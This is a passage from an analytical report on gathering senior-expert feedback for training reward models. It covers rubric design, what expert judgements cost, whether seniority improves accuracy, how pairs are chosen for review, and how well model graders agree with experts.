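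The two results are compatible, because agreement on how to apply criteria doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones. Suppose the lawyer had forgotten the exemption for data breaches. Without that row, draft C would score 9 out of 9 and draft B would score 3. A dozen lawyers could agree on every verdict, and the rubric would still rank a dangerous draft first.

Having a second expert review the rubric only partly solves this. A reviewer can easily see that a criterion is wrong, but has to think independently to notice that one is missing. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure with the same weakness for medical consultations. A model drafted lists of questions a doctor should ask a patient, and three clinical experts voted on whether to keep each question, which needed two votes to stay. The experts could also suggest changes to the wording. This is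 much quicker than writing the lists from scratch, but a vote can't add a question the model never proposed, and it discards one that only the specialist on the panel knows is vital.

A better check is to have two or three experts write rubrics separately, then apply all of them to the same set of answers. If the rubrics rank the answers in the same order, differences in wording and length don't matter much. If the rankings differ, the developer can look for the criterion that caused the difference and ask the experts whether it belongs. Having every expert apply every rubric also separates disagreement about the criteria from differences in strictness.

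### Criteria that experts can't put into words

Rubrics also depend on experts being able to say what they look for. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and the reasons for their scores on some example proposals.

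The researchers then used AlphaEdit, a method that makes small, targeted changes to a model's internal settings, to try to make a model give the same scores as each expert. Given information about an expert's background, the model matched the expert's exact score 29% of the time on average. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the match rate for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. The average fall was about 3 percentage points. Adding the experts' reasoning as well also produced a lower match rate than background information alone for seven of the nine.

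Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can use but not fully describe. Neonatal nurses, for example, have recognised infections before they could explain how. If business experts judge proposals in a similar way, a list of their stated criteria will leave out part of what they base their judgments on.

The results are too weak to establish this. The percentages suggest that the researchers tested the model on about 40 to 150 scores per expert. If so, six of the seven falls are only one to three scores each. If criteria made no difference and each change were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least seven of the eight changes would go in the same direction about 7% of the time.

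The method may also explain the poor result. Researchers have mostly used model editing to change facts, such as who holds an office, which is very different from inserting a description of how someone judges innovation. Lin and colleagues tried one editing method on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a larger model might have made better use of the same description. They also didn't test the more obvious approach of putting the expert's criteria in the prompt.

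The experts also wrote their criteria after the scoring, so they may have described how they thought they should judge rather than how they had judged. Their standards may also have changed in the meantime. When the researchers asked them to score again about three months after the first round, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest had shifted by one point. This check may have covered as few as eight proposals, since the percentages reported for it are all multiples of 12.5. But if experts match their own earlier scores that rarely, no model could match them very often, and a 29% match looks less like failure.

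The model matched experts much better on technical validity (36%) than on innovativeness (4%). Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to how much of the evidence for each criterion is in the proposal itself. The figure for market size was 34%, which fits this explanation poorly because judging market size requires outside knowledge.

The study gives developers good reason to test a rubric before they trust it, though it doesn't show that stated criteria are useless. For example, a lawyer could choose the better clause in each of 100 pairs, then write her rubric after reviewing half of them. The developer would apply the rubric to the other half and check how often the result matches her choice. A reasonable target is the rate at which another lawyer agrees with her. If the rubric matches her choices much less often than that, she can review the pairs it got wrong and try to name what it missed.

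### Which form suits which task

No study has tested all five forms on the same professional task, so the choices below rest partly on the evidence above and partly on what each form can record.

| Task | Suitable feedback | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Checking figures, required terms and known dangers | Rubric | Include penalties, and don't let minor points make up for a serious omission |
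| Judging strategy, persuasiveness or overall usefulness | Comparison with a short reason | Keep the choice even if the reason seems incomplete |
| Repairing a draft that is nearly right | Edit | Tag corrections separately from matters of style |
| Deciding whether an answer is fit to use | Score with a description of each level | Have all the experts mark some of the same answers |
| Starting on an unfamiliar kind of task | Comparisons with reasons, then a rubric | Test the rubric on comparisons it wasn't based on |

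Most professional work contains several of these tasks. For the payroll contract, a rubric suits the cap and the exemption, because lawyers can check for both and a model grader can apply the same checks to every new draft. It is harder to write a criterion for whether the clause is too aggressive for a supplier that the buyer badly needs, and a comparison between two legally sound drafts would capture that better. The developer can use the rubric to reject drafts with serious faults, so that graceful writing can't make up for a missing exemption, and then rank the rest with a reward model trained on comparisons.

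Rubrics are least suitable when experts can recognise good work but the criteria they write don't predict which answers they prefer. Developers should then keep collecting comparisons, even though these give less information about each answer, because precise scores on the wrong criteria will train the model to do the wrong thing more reliably.

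## What does senior-expert judgement cost?

The published cost of a single judgement ranges from ten cents for a general preference pair to $86 for a comparison of two pieces of professional work. Most of that gap comes from how long the work takes to read, because hourly pay in these studies varies much less than the time per judgement. Hourly pay is only part of the total cost, and there is little evidence on whether more senior experts make better judgements.

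### What an hour of GDPval grading buys

GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, gives the most detailed account of how long expert grading takes. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time. Later comparisons of the same task were probably quicker, since the grader already knew the request and files. A developer can therefore save money by having each expert judge several responses to one task, but an expert who misreads the request will then misjudge all of them.

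A comparison took an expert 109 minutes, which cost $86 at median US wages. Doing the task itself took 404 minutes and cost $361, so for about the price of four comparisons, a developer could buy one more finished piece of work for the model to imitate. Patwardhan and colleagues think experts this experienced would charge more than the median wage.

For each model, the team collected three outputs on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. At over an hour each, these would take one person about a year of full-time work.

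The graders agreed 71% of the time. Assuming that every verdict names a winner, that all graders are equally accurate and that they make mistakes independently, two graders who are each right with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 71% then implies that each grader was right 82% of the time. By the information formula used earlier, that accuracy gives 0.33 bits per comparison, or about 0.18 bits per hour.

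The graders could also call a tie, and the 71% gives partial credit for ties:

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

H is a grader's verdict, scored 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Opposite verdicts count as no agreement, and a tie against a winner counts as half. Two graders would get an agreement score of 71% if they picked opposite winners 29% of the time and otherwise agreed, or if they never picked opposite winners but only one of them called a tie in 58% of cases.

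The table shows how much the estimate depends on such details. Every row is consistent with 71% agreement.

| Assumption | Accuracy when naming a winner | Bits per comparison | Cost per bit at $86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties, independent mistakes | 82% | 0.33 | $260 |
| A fifth of verdicts are ties, called at random | 89% | 0.39 | $220 |
| Graders all call ties on the same fifth of pairs | 76% | 0.17 | $520 |
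| No ties, but all graders make the same mistake on 10% of pairs | 72% | 0.14 | $600 |

Mistakes that graders share do the most damage because they look like agreement. One possible source is that graders could sometimes tell which work came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who dislike machine writing could all have marked such work down.

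The estimate is probably too high for RLHF. Experts agreed more when the model was weak, because its work was easier to distinguish from a professional's. The responses in a preference pair are usually closer in quality than a model's work and a professional's, so each verdict will provide less information.

However, the calculation counts only the choice of winner, and GDPval's graders also wrote detailed justifications. In a follow-up, other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. They rated about 3% of these failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, while the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In about 23% of the ratings, they thought the model's work was better than the human's. An expert who has spent 109 minutes on a task needs only a few more seconds to rate how bad the losing answer is, so it makes sense to ask for that rating too.

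### The price of a judgement

Shorter answers cost far less to judge. The six physicians who rated answers to patients' questions for Bologna and colleagues earned $25 an hour. At that rate, rating a whole answer cost $1.66, and rating it sentence by sentence cost $3.19. A preference pair contains two answers, so reading both as carefully as for a whole-answer rating would cost about $3.32.

General preference pairs are cheaper still. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for roughly nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The annotators could use search engines and AI models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so the true cost may have been higher.

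*Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison from university teaching. It collects research proposals by computer science students in Germany and the students' reviews of one another's drafts. Instructors on ordinary university salaries graded both.

| Judgement | Who made it | Time | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing pieces of professional work | Professionals in the same occupation | 109 minutes | $86 at median wages | Patwardhan and colleagues |
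| Grading a proposal on 36 criteria and writing feedback | University instructors | 1–2 hours | Part of salary | Zyska and colleagues |
| Grading a student's review on 24 criteria | University instructors | 20–40 minutes | Part of salary | Zyska and colleagues |
| Rating a medical answer sentence by sentence | Physicians | 7.7 minutes | $3.19 | Bologna and colleagues |
| Rating a whole medical answer | Physicians | 4 minutes | $1.66 | Bologna and colleagues |
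| Choosing between two general answers | Trained annotators | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10–$0.70 | Liu and colleagues |

One GDPval comparison cost as much as 120 to 860 general pairs, partly because the general pairs were easier to judge. Liu and colleagues prioritized questions with objective answers and discarded pairs that annotators couldn't decide. They also found pairs that only a domain expert could judge, and considered AI models with search tools the only practical alternative to paying experts.

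How long a judgement takes depends on what the expert has to do as well as on the length of the text. The student drafts averaged 528 words, but grading one took an hour or two because the instructor had to apply 36 criteria, comment on individual passages and write a review. A developer who wants only a preference could get it much faster. Marking sentences in a short text is also quick if the expert has to read it closely anyway. *MedPAIR* (2025) reports that physician trainees took 3.3 minutes to answer a medical exam question and mark how relevant each sentence of the patient's case was.

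### What the expert receives and what the developer pays

None of the dollar figures in the table is the full price of an expert. The $86 was calculated from national wage statistics and is not a fee anyone received. The physicians' $25 an hour is a fee, but it excludes the time the researchers spent finding them, and it is far less than a doctor earns in an American hospital. Bologna and colleagues hired the physicians through Upwork, a freelance website, and say the rate matched what the physicians had asked for.

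Earlier studies paid similar or lower rates. According to *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), doctors earned an average of $13.88 to $19.05 an hour, depending on the task. *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023) reports a total cost of a little over $3,700 for three Upwork annotators. They worked at most 46 hours each, so the cost was at least $27 an hour. Freelance websites are open to doctors in countries with lower wages, which may explain part of the gap.

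Commercial rates can be much higher. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour. At that rate, a 109-minute comparison would cost about $730 in fees, or roughly $2,200 per bit under the simplest assumptions above. This is an advertised rate for one profession, so it is a poor guide to what the average lawyer receives, and a worse one to what physicians, bankers or engineers are paid.

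The developer also pays the recruiter. If the recruiter keeps, for illustration, 25% of what the developer pays, an expert who receives $400 an hour costs the developer about $533 an hour. Anyone comparing quotes needs to know which of these two figures each quote gives, and whether the price covers reviewing the work and replacing bad labels.

Even a detailed budget can be hard to interpret. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical test of 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria for judging an answer. Physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case, and other physicians spent another 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. The total across the three levels of difficulty is between 34,600 and 39,600 hours. Zheng and colleagues put the cost at about RMB 1.6 million, which they call an order-of-magnitude figure. That works out at RMB 40 to 46 an hour, or roughly $6, which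 is so low for hospital physicians that the sum probably leaves out part of their pay, or the hours are overestimates.

### Costs outside the hourly rate

Finding and screening experts takes time before any judging begins. OpenAI required at least four years' experience from the professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks, and put them through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. It accepted fewer than 10% of applicants as task writers. Bologna and colleagues checked credentials and ran two pilot studies in which physicians had to explain any large disagreement with the others, but they warn that some credentials could still be outdated, overstated or false.

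Training continues after recruitment. In the German course, the first group of instructors graded some early items together and then met every week to discuss difficult cases. A one-hour meeting of ten senior professionals costs as much as ten hours of grading.

Getting more verdicts on the same pair raises the cost faster than it adds information. If GDPval's graders were each right 82% of the time and made independent mistakes, three verdicts on a pair would carry 0.66 bits, about twice as much as one verdict, at three times the price. It is cheaper to have one expert check another's work. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, one Chinese physician annotated each item and another then checked and corrected it. This can catch slips, but the checker sees the first verdict and may defer to it. To measure agreement, the researchers therefore had two physicians independently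 annotate each of 1,000 items, and got a kappa of 0.69.

Writing and checking the questions can cost more than answering them. In the 2019 study of clinical trials, one doctor wrote each question for 99 cents, a second answered it for 58 cents, and a third verified the answer for 27 cents. Answering made up less than a third of the $1.84 total.

Some expert work goes unused. Zheng and colleagues let physicians revise a case up to three times before discarding it. They also excluded cases on which AI models scored above 50%, because the test was meant to be hard. A developer may similarly pay experts to judge pairs that turn out to be broken, duplicated or too easy to be useful.

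Tired experts cost the same per hour but may judge less accurately. If a grader's accuracy falls from 82% to 75% late in the day, each verdict carries about two-fifths less information. There is little evidence on how quickly accuracy falls. The physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study found rating answers sentence by sentence more mentally demanding than rating them whole (4.5 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale) but less frustrating (1.5 against 2.5). With only six physicians, neither difference is strong evidence.

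Confidentiality limits what experts can judge. A lawyer's most instructive contracts belong to her clients, so she has to invent a case or remove anything that could identify the clients. Zheng and colleagues removed patients' identifiers and any unnecessary dates and personal details. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that required personal information or proprietary software. Removing details takes time and can leave experts without the context they need to agree. For example, someone may remove an age or a date that seems unnecessary but turns out to determine the treatment.

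Senior experts also give up other work. An hour of grading might mean that a surgeon postpones an operation or a law partner's firm loses fees. Some experts will grade in the evening instead, which costs their employer less but makes fatigue more likely. A developer may therefore get better judgements from a few short sessions a week than from one long one, even if the short sessions cost more to organise.

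In an invented example, a developer needs 1,000 usable comparisons of contracts. Each takes a lawyer 90 minutes at $200 an hour, so the obvious estimate is $300 per comparison.

| Item | Running cost per usable comparison |
|---|---|
| One lawyer's fee | $300 |
| Adding a recruiter that keeps 25% of the developer's payment | $400 |
| Adding an independent second opinion | $800 |
| Discarding 10% of the comparisons after paying for them | $889 |
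| Adding five hours of paid training for each of 40 lawyers | $942 |

The final cost is more than three times the lawyer's fee, not counting the developer's own staff. Most of the increase comes from the second opinion. Training adds only $53 per comparison because the developer spreads its cost over 1,000 comparisons. Training the same 40 lawyers for only 100 comparisons would add $533 to each, so a small project should use fewer lawyers.

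### Does seniority improve judgements?

Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians judge the same answers from 11 AI models to 250 cases. The first group had 80 residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, and 10 attending physicians, who have finished it. The second had 39 attending physicians and six doctors more senior than that. The two groups' judgements gave 82,500 matched decisions about whether an answer met a criterion.

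The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well the groups matched on criteria that were met and on criteria that were not. The mean was 0.77, with a range of 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model. Because the groups marked about half of the criteria as met, a score of 0.77 means they agreed on roughly 77% of decisions.

This is compatible with the senior group being more accurate than the residents, less accurate, or equally accurate. If the two groups made independent mistakes, they would agree on 77% of decisions if both were right 87% of the time. They would also agree on 77% if either group were right 95% of the time and the other 80%. Without a separate set of correct answers, we can't tell from this comparison which possibility is true.

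It also lacks a baseline. Two groups of residents might also agree on 77% of decisions, in which case the disagreement would not be due to seniority. The groups also differed in size, and the numbers of annotators and checkers varied between models.

Many of the disagreements seem to have been about how to read the criteria. In one case, a patient with diabetes had high blood pressure, chest tightness and near-fainting. The model's answer covered the warning signs in general terms, but several criteria required specific guidance, such as when to seek emergency care. The two groups differed on whether general advice was enough to meet them. Twenty years of practice may not help with that question, and a clearer criterion would probably help more.

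All three AI graders that Zheng and colleagues tested agreed more with the mostly resident group than with the senior one. That doesn't mean the residents were more accurate, because residents and AI models might both apply criteria more literally than the seniors do, or miss the same faults.

The German course allows a comparison of a different kind of experience. One group of instructors discussed how to grade in weekly sessions. Another learned from written guidelines, a recorded video and a discussion with experienced members of the first group. Two instructors independently graded each draft and student review, with the second grading done after the course ended.

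Their agreement looks high or low depending on the measure. Weighted percent agreement was 0.79 for proposals and 0.89 for student reviews, while Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.20 and 0.13. On some criteria, over 90% of the scores were the same, which inflates percent agreement. Zyska and colleagues still prefer the weighted figure for those criteria because alpha can be misleading when scores vary so little.

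In one example, two instructors thought that a proposal on AI in cancer research lacked a clear research question, but one gave it 1 out of 2 on that criterion and the other gave it 0.

This design can't show the value of seniority either. It too lacks correct scores to compare the instructors' scores with, and the second group may have adopted the first group's habits, since it learned partly from them. Long experience in a profession also isn't the same as practice with a set of grading criteria. An eminent professor may be new to criteria that a junior instructor has used all semester.

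A better test would give residents and senior physicians the same pairs, some with planted errors, and record their accuracy and time. At least two people from each level should judge every pair, so the developer can compare disagreement within a level with disagreement between levels. Everyone should get the same training first, or the test will partly measure who had more practice with the form.

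The developer could use the results to work out how large a premium is worth paying for senior verdicts. If junior doctors were right 80% of the time and senior ones 90%, a senior verdict would carry 1.9 times as much information as a junior one and be worth up to 1.9 times the price. At three times the price, the developer would do better to buy more junior verdicts, unless the juniors tend to miss the same faults. On a pair with such a fault, a senior physician who catches it may be worth far more than 1.9 times the price.

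## Which judgements should go to senior experts?

Senior experts are worth their price mainly on the pairs that cheaper raters get wrong. A developer can't know in advance which pairs those are, so it has to rely on signs such as a split vote or a low-confidence model prediction. These signs don't reveal the mistakes that all the cheaper raters make confidently, so senior experts also need to check some randomly chosen pairs. There is less evidence than one might expect that careful selection works better than choosing all the pairs at random.

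### Dividing the work

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers about commercial contracts and can afford 500 verdicts from senior lawyers. Models and junior lawyers will have to judge most of the pairs. The senior lawyers could begin by judging 100 pairs, explaining their reasons and turning them into instructions for the other judges. If they decide that an answer containing a clause with no cap on liability can never win, the other judges can apply that rule to every pair in which it comes up.

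The senior experts could give another 250 verdicts on hard cases and use the last 150 to audit random pairs that the cheaper raters have already labelled. If they find no serious mistakes in the 150 pairs, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the cheaper raters' labels contain one. If they find 15, about a tenth of the labels are wrong, and the developer should fix the instructions before buying more. This split between the three jobs is only an illustration, and there seems to be no published test of which split works best.

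A small medical study gives a good reason to start with standards. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult cases that clinicians had written, with 184 criteria for a good answer. All three models failed the same 55 of the 108 criteria that the clinicians had marked as critical. In one case, the patient had asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The models all ruled out the drug labetalol because of the asthma, when they should have weighed its benefits against the risk.

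The same three models then graded all the answers against the clinicians' criteria, and each matched the clinicians' verdicts more than nine times in ten. They could usually tell that a point was missing once an expert had written it down, even though they often hadn't thought of it themselves. A model grader without those criteria might well overlook the same points. (The agreement figure has a weakness, which comes up below.)

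### Three signs that a pair needs an expert

The simplest way to choose which judgements go to senior experts is to use the reward model's uncertainty. If the model gives one answer a 52% chance of being preferred, the developer sends the pair to a senior lawyer, and if it gives 97%, the developer keeps the model's prediction. But as the robot example showed, a prediction may also be close to 50% because the two answers are equally good, in which case the lawyer's judgement adds nothing.

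Uncertainty also fails to flag the mistakes a model makes confidently. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels from crowdworkers or from language models. They then checked how confident the classifiers were when they made mistakes.

| Source of the training labels | Share of mistakes made with over 90% confidence |
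|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21–39% |

A reviewer who saw only the low-confidence comments would miss more of the mistakes if a language model supplied the labels. The same may be true of a reward model trained mostly on a model grader's verdicts.

Disagreement among cheaper raters is another sign that a judgement should go to a senior expert. For example, three junior lawyers or three different models can judge each pair, and a senior lawyer then judges the pairs they disagree on. Hakimi and colleagues had a domain expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The crowd was split on at least ten of the 14 comments where the expert disagreed with the majority, so sending the expert only the comments with split votes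 would have caught at least those ten.

Sending split votes to senior experts works only if the raters vote before they discuss the items. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, had groups of three models label texts from finance, law and biomedicine, then read one another's reasons and label them again. After two rounds the models agreed almost perfectly, and fewer than ten items still had no consensus. Accuracy also improved, but the groups still settled on some wrong answers when one model had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its labels, right or wrong, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes changed correct ones. A developer who looked for split votes after such a discussion would find almost none, although many labels were still wrong.

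A more ambitious approach is to predict how much each senior verdict would improve the reward model:

priority = predicted improvement ÷ cost of the verdict

When two pairs have equally split votes, the one whose verdict would improve the reward model more should go to a senior expert first. For example, a pair that depends on a liability cap found in 300 other pairs should go before one that depends on an odd clause found nowhere else. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early version of this idea. It trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with any given mixture of human and model labels, then picked the mixture with the best predicted performance. That mixture produced a better reward model than either human or model labels alone. But the predictor learned from about 10,000 pairs that had both kinds of label, and a developer who is short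 of senior verdicts will have far fewer.

### Choosing the expert as well as the question

Later work also considers who should answer. Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025), in *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, tried to match biomedical questions to experts. Their system learned partly from authorship, counting an expert as a match for any question that came from a paper they wrote. It treated all other pairings as unknown rather than as mismatches, since a cancer researcher may know the answer to a question about sepsis without having published on it.

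The system then chose questions and experts together. It earned a higher reward when the new answers improved the model more, the questions differed more from one another, and the answers cost less. Wu and colleagues tested it with one doctor and four PhD-level researchers, who answered questions that the model, Llama 2 7B, could not answer. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo judged that the newly trained model's answer captured the main point of the reference answer.

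| How the questions were chosen | How the expert was chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 7.5% |
| By estimated influence on the model | At random | 9.2% |
| By estimated influence on the model | Cheapest | 11.4% |
| By estimated influence on the model | Closest match to the question | 12.5% |
| Wu and colleagues' system | Wu and colleagues' system | 15.2% |

The middle three rows all use the same method to choose questions and differ only in how the expert was chosen. Choosing the closest-matching expert instead of a random one added 3.3 percentage points, about twice the gain from choosing better questions. Even picking the cheapest expert every time beat picking one at random, presumably because the budget then bought more answers.

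The $100 budget was hypothetical. The experts answered during their normal working hours, and Wu and colleagues priced the doctor's answers at 50 cents each and the others' at 10 or 20 cents. At those prices, $100 buys between 200 and 1,000 answers, but at GDPval's $86 it would buy only one comparison. A system that learns by trying out different choices needs far more than one. The experts also supplied answers for the model to imitate, not preferences. A developer with a small panel can probably just ask the lawyers what they specialise in and send the tax questions to the tax lawyer.

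### What curation added to Skywork's reward models

The largest public attempt to combine human and model labels produced Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking them. People verified a small part of the data, and language models guided by their verdicts checked much of the rest.

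The work began with eight rounds in which people and models both took part. In each round, the researchers tested the current reward model on pairs that people had labelled. They then looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data, taking more of them where the reward model had done badly. If P is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people preferred, the number of similar pairs was:

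- 8, if P was 50% or less
- 8 × (1 − P), rounded up, if P was above 50%

The researchers therefore added eight similar pairs for each pair that the reward model got wrong, and one for each pair that it got right with 95% confidence. Language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After the eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs. They processed the remaining tens of millions without further human labelling.

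In a test on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve Liu and colleagues' initial reward model, but adding checked pairs kept improving it. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of that version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Swapping the labels on some of the rejected pairs and adding them to the training data raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many rejected pairs had the wrong winner.

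Liu and colleagues also compared people and models as checkers in the first round. Checking by language models alone improved the reward model's score by 0.1 points, and checking by people improved it by 2.3. A further experiment shows that what the people had to work with mattered a great deal:

| What the annotators had | Gain over the starting score of 71.0 |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
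| The same, plus a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, AI assistants and a full checking procedure | 3.2 |

Annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may only reflect differences between the sets. People who saw only the text may have added no more than the language models did. A developer who hires senior lawyers but doesn't give them access to case law could be wasting most of their fees.

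The experiments don't show which pairs should go to senior experts, because Liu and colleagues didn't compare giving annotators selected pairs with random ones. Their results support checking labels carefully, whoever provides them.

### Does selection beat picking at random?

Hakimi and colleagues compared random selection with four other ways of choosing comments to train their hate-speech classifiers. They started each classifier on 30 labelled comments and added 50 more in each of ten rounds. Two of the four methods chose comments for which the classifier's predictions were uncertain, and the other two chose varied comments. None reliably beat random selection, whether the labels came from people or from models.

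Entropy, the simplest uncertainty method, scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations of classifier and label source, but only by small margins. With human labels, it averaged 0.658 over the ten rounds, compared with 0.647 for random picks (1 would be perfect). After the last of these rounds, it was ahead on all four classifiers, by 0.002 to 0.026. Selection seems to have helped slightly but unreliably.

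Having a model label everything was a cheaper alternative to selection in the study. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels for nearly 25,000 comments beat classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels in three of four cases, at about a tenth of the cost. The final test still used the crowdworkers' majority verdicts as the correct answers.

Selection may help more with preference pairs than it did with the TikTok comments. A language model had already removed nine-tenths of those comments as irrelevant, which left less for the selection methods to filter out. A raw collection of preference pairs probably contains many near-duplicates and many pairs with an obvious winner, and skipping those saves work. Expert labels also cost more. Hakimi and colleagues paid about eight cents per label, so a method that saved one label in ten would hardly have been worth setting up. At $86 per comparison, the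 same saving would pay for a good deal of engineering.

But selection could also do worse, because many of the pairs that are hardest for a reward model are matters of taste. Senior lawyers may disagree on those for reasons that more labels won't resolve. Shen and colleagues found that selection helped with preference pairs, but their labels came from an existing reward model, so that kind of human disagreement was absent.

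A developer can test at little extra cost whether selecting pairs for senior lawyers works better than choosing them at random. It could give the lawyers 200 selected pairs and 200 random ones, train a reward model on each set, and compare the two models on another 100 random pairs that the lawyers have also judged. The developer can also use the random pairs to check the cheap labels. With samples this small, the test will reveal only a large difference, but a small one wouldn't justify a complicated system for choosing pairs.

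### How well do model graders match experts?

The less a developer can trust its model grader, the more pairs senior experts have to review. A developer can start from the GDPval grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained in 2025, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

The gap is larger than it looks, because the experts' own mistakes pull both figures down. Under the simplest assumptions used earlier, agreement of 71% means that each expert is right 82% of the time. If the grader's mistakes are independent of the experts', a grader with accuracy a agrees with an expert at this rate:

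agreement = a × 0.82 + (1 − a) × 0.18

The grader has to be right about 74% of the time for that to equal about 66%. Each of that grader's verdicts carries roughly half as much information as an expert's.

Patwardhan and colleagues' grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less closely with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. They note that models often favour their own answers. They also left 12 of the 220 tasks out of the comparison, mostly because the grader couldn't go online, run programming languages other than Python or handle sounds other than speech well. Tasks that need these abilities have to go to people, however confident the grader is.

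Tseng and colleagues ran a simpler test of whether models could reproduce labels that experts had agreed on. The standard models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, matched between 63% and 69% of the labels on average. Those models are now old, but the variation within a single profession is still relevant. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the experts on 86.5% of the items in one legal dataset and 47% in another. A developer should therefore measure a grader's accuracy separately for each kind of task, rather than for a whole field such as law.

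The newest figures are much higher. In Ismail and colleagues' study, the three model graders matched the clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 verdicts. The clinicians marked 38% of the criteria as met, so a grader that passed the same share at random would have agreed with them about 53% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.85 to 0.89.

Much of the rise from 66% must come from the difference in task. Ismail and colleagues' graders decided whether an answer met one written criterion, while GDPval's grader had to compare two whole pieces of work with no agreed list of what mattered. Ismail and colleagues also mention MedHELM, a 2025 set of medical tests on which a jury of models had an ICC of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. So a grader can agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other and still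 disagree with them a lot. None of these studies measured how often a 2026 model agrees with senior experts about preference pairs, which is the figure a developer would most want.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

The 93% figure has another problem. Ismail and colleagues sent a verdict back to the clinician for a second look only when at least two of the three graders disagreed with it. The paper doesn't make clear whether the agreement figures date from before or after this recheck.

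An invented example shows why that matters. A clinician and a model grader each give 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts:

| Who is right | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Both | 790 |
| Only the grader | 60 |
| Only the clinician | 110 |
| Neither | 40 |

The clinician and the grader agree on 830 of 1,000 verdicts (83%), including 40 that both got wrong. The clinician then rechecks the 170 disagreements, corrects all 60 of her mistakes and keeps her other 110 verdicts. Agreement rises to 89%, although the grader has not improved. If she also changes 30 correct verdicts to match the grader's, agreement rises to 92% but the labels get worse.

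The recheck is still worth doing, because it raises the number of correct labels from 900 to 960 if she keeps the ones she got right. But the agreement figure afterwards is a poor measure of the grader's quality, and the 40 shared mistakes remain. A developer needs a senior expert most for these mistakes, since nothing else in the process will reveal them.

Skywork's automatic stage had a similar gap. If a pair's original label matched the reward model's preference, Liu and colleagues could keep the pair without using a language model to check it again. Any mistake that the label and the reward model shared would have entered the training data.

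A developer can avoid most of the trouble by recording agreement before the recheck and including some agreed items in it. In the example, about 5% of the agreed verdicts are wrong, so rechecking 100 of them would find about five mistakes. The developer could then estimate that about 40 remain in the whole set. The recheck works best if a different expert does it without knowing which items were disputed or which verdict came from the model.

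### Correcting a grader with a small expert sample

A random sample that both the grader and the experts have judged can also correct the grader's overall results. Suppose a developer wants to know how often senior lawyers would prefer model A's answers to model B's. The grader judges every pair of answers and gives A a win rate of 62%. On a random sample of those pairs, the grader gives A 60% and the lawyers give it 55%.

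corrected win rate = grader's rate on all pairs + (experts' rate on the sample − grader's rate on the sample)

The result is 62 + (55 − 60), or 57%. The lawyers' 55% is also a reasonable estimate, but the sample was slightly unfavourable to A, since the grader gave A 60% there and 62% overall. The formula corrects for this difference and uses the lawyers' judgements to remove the grader's bias towards A.

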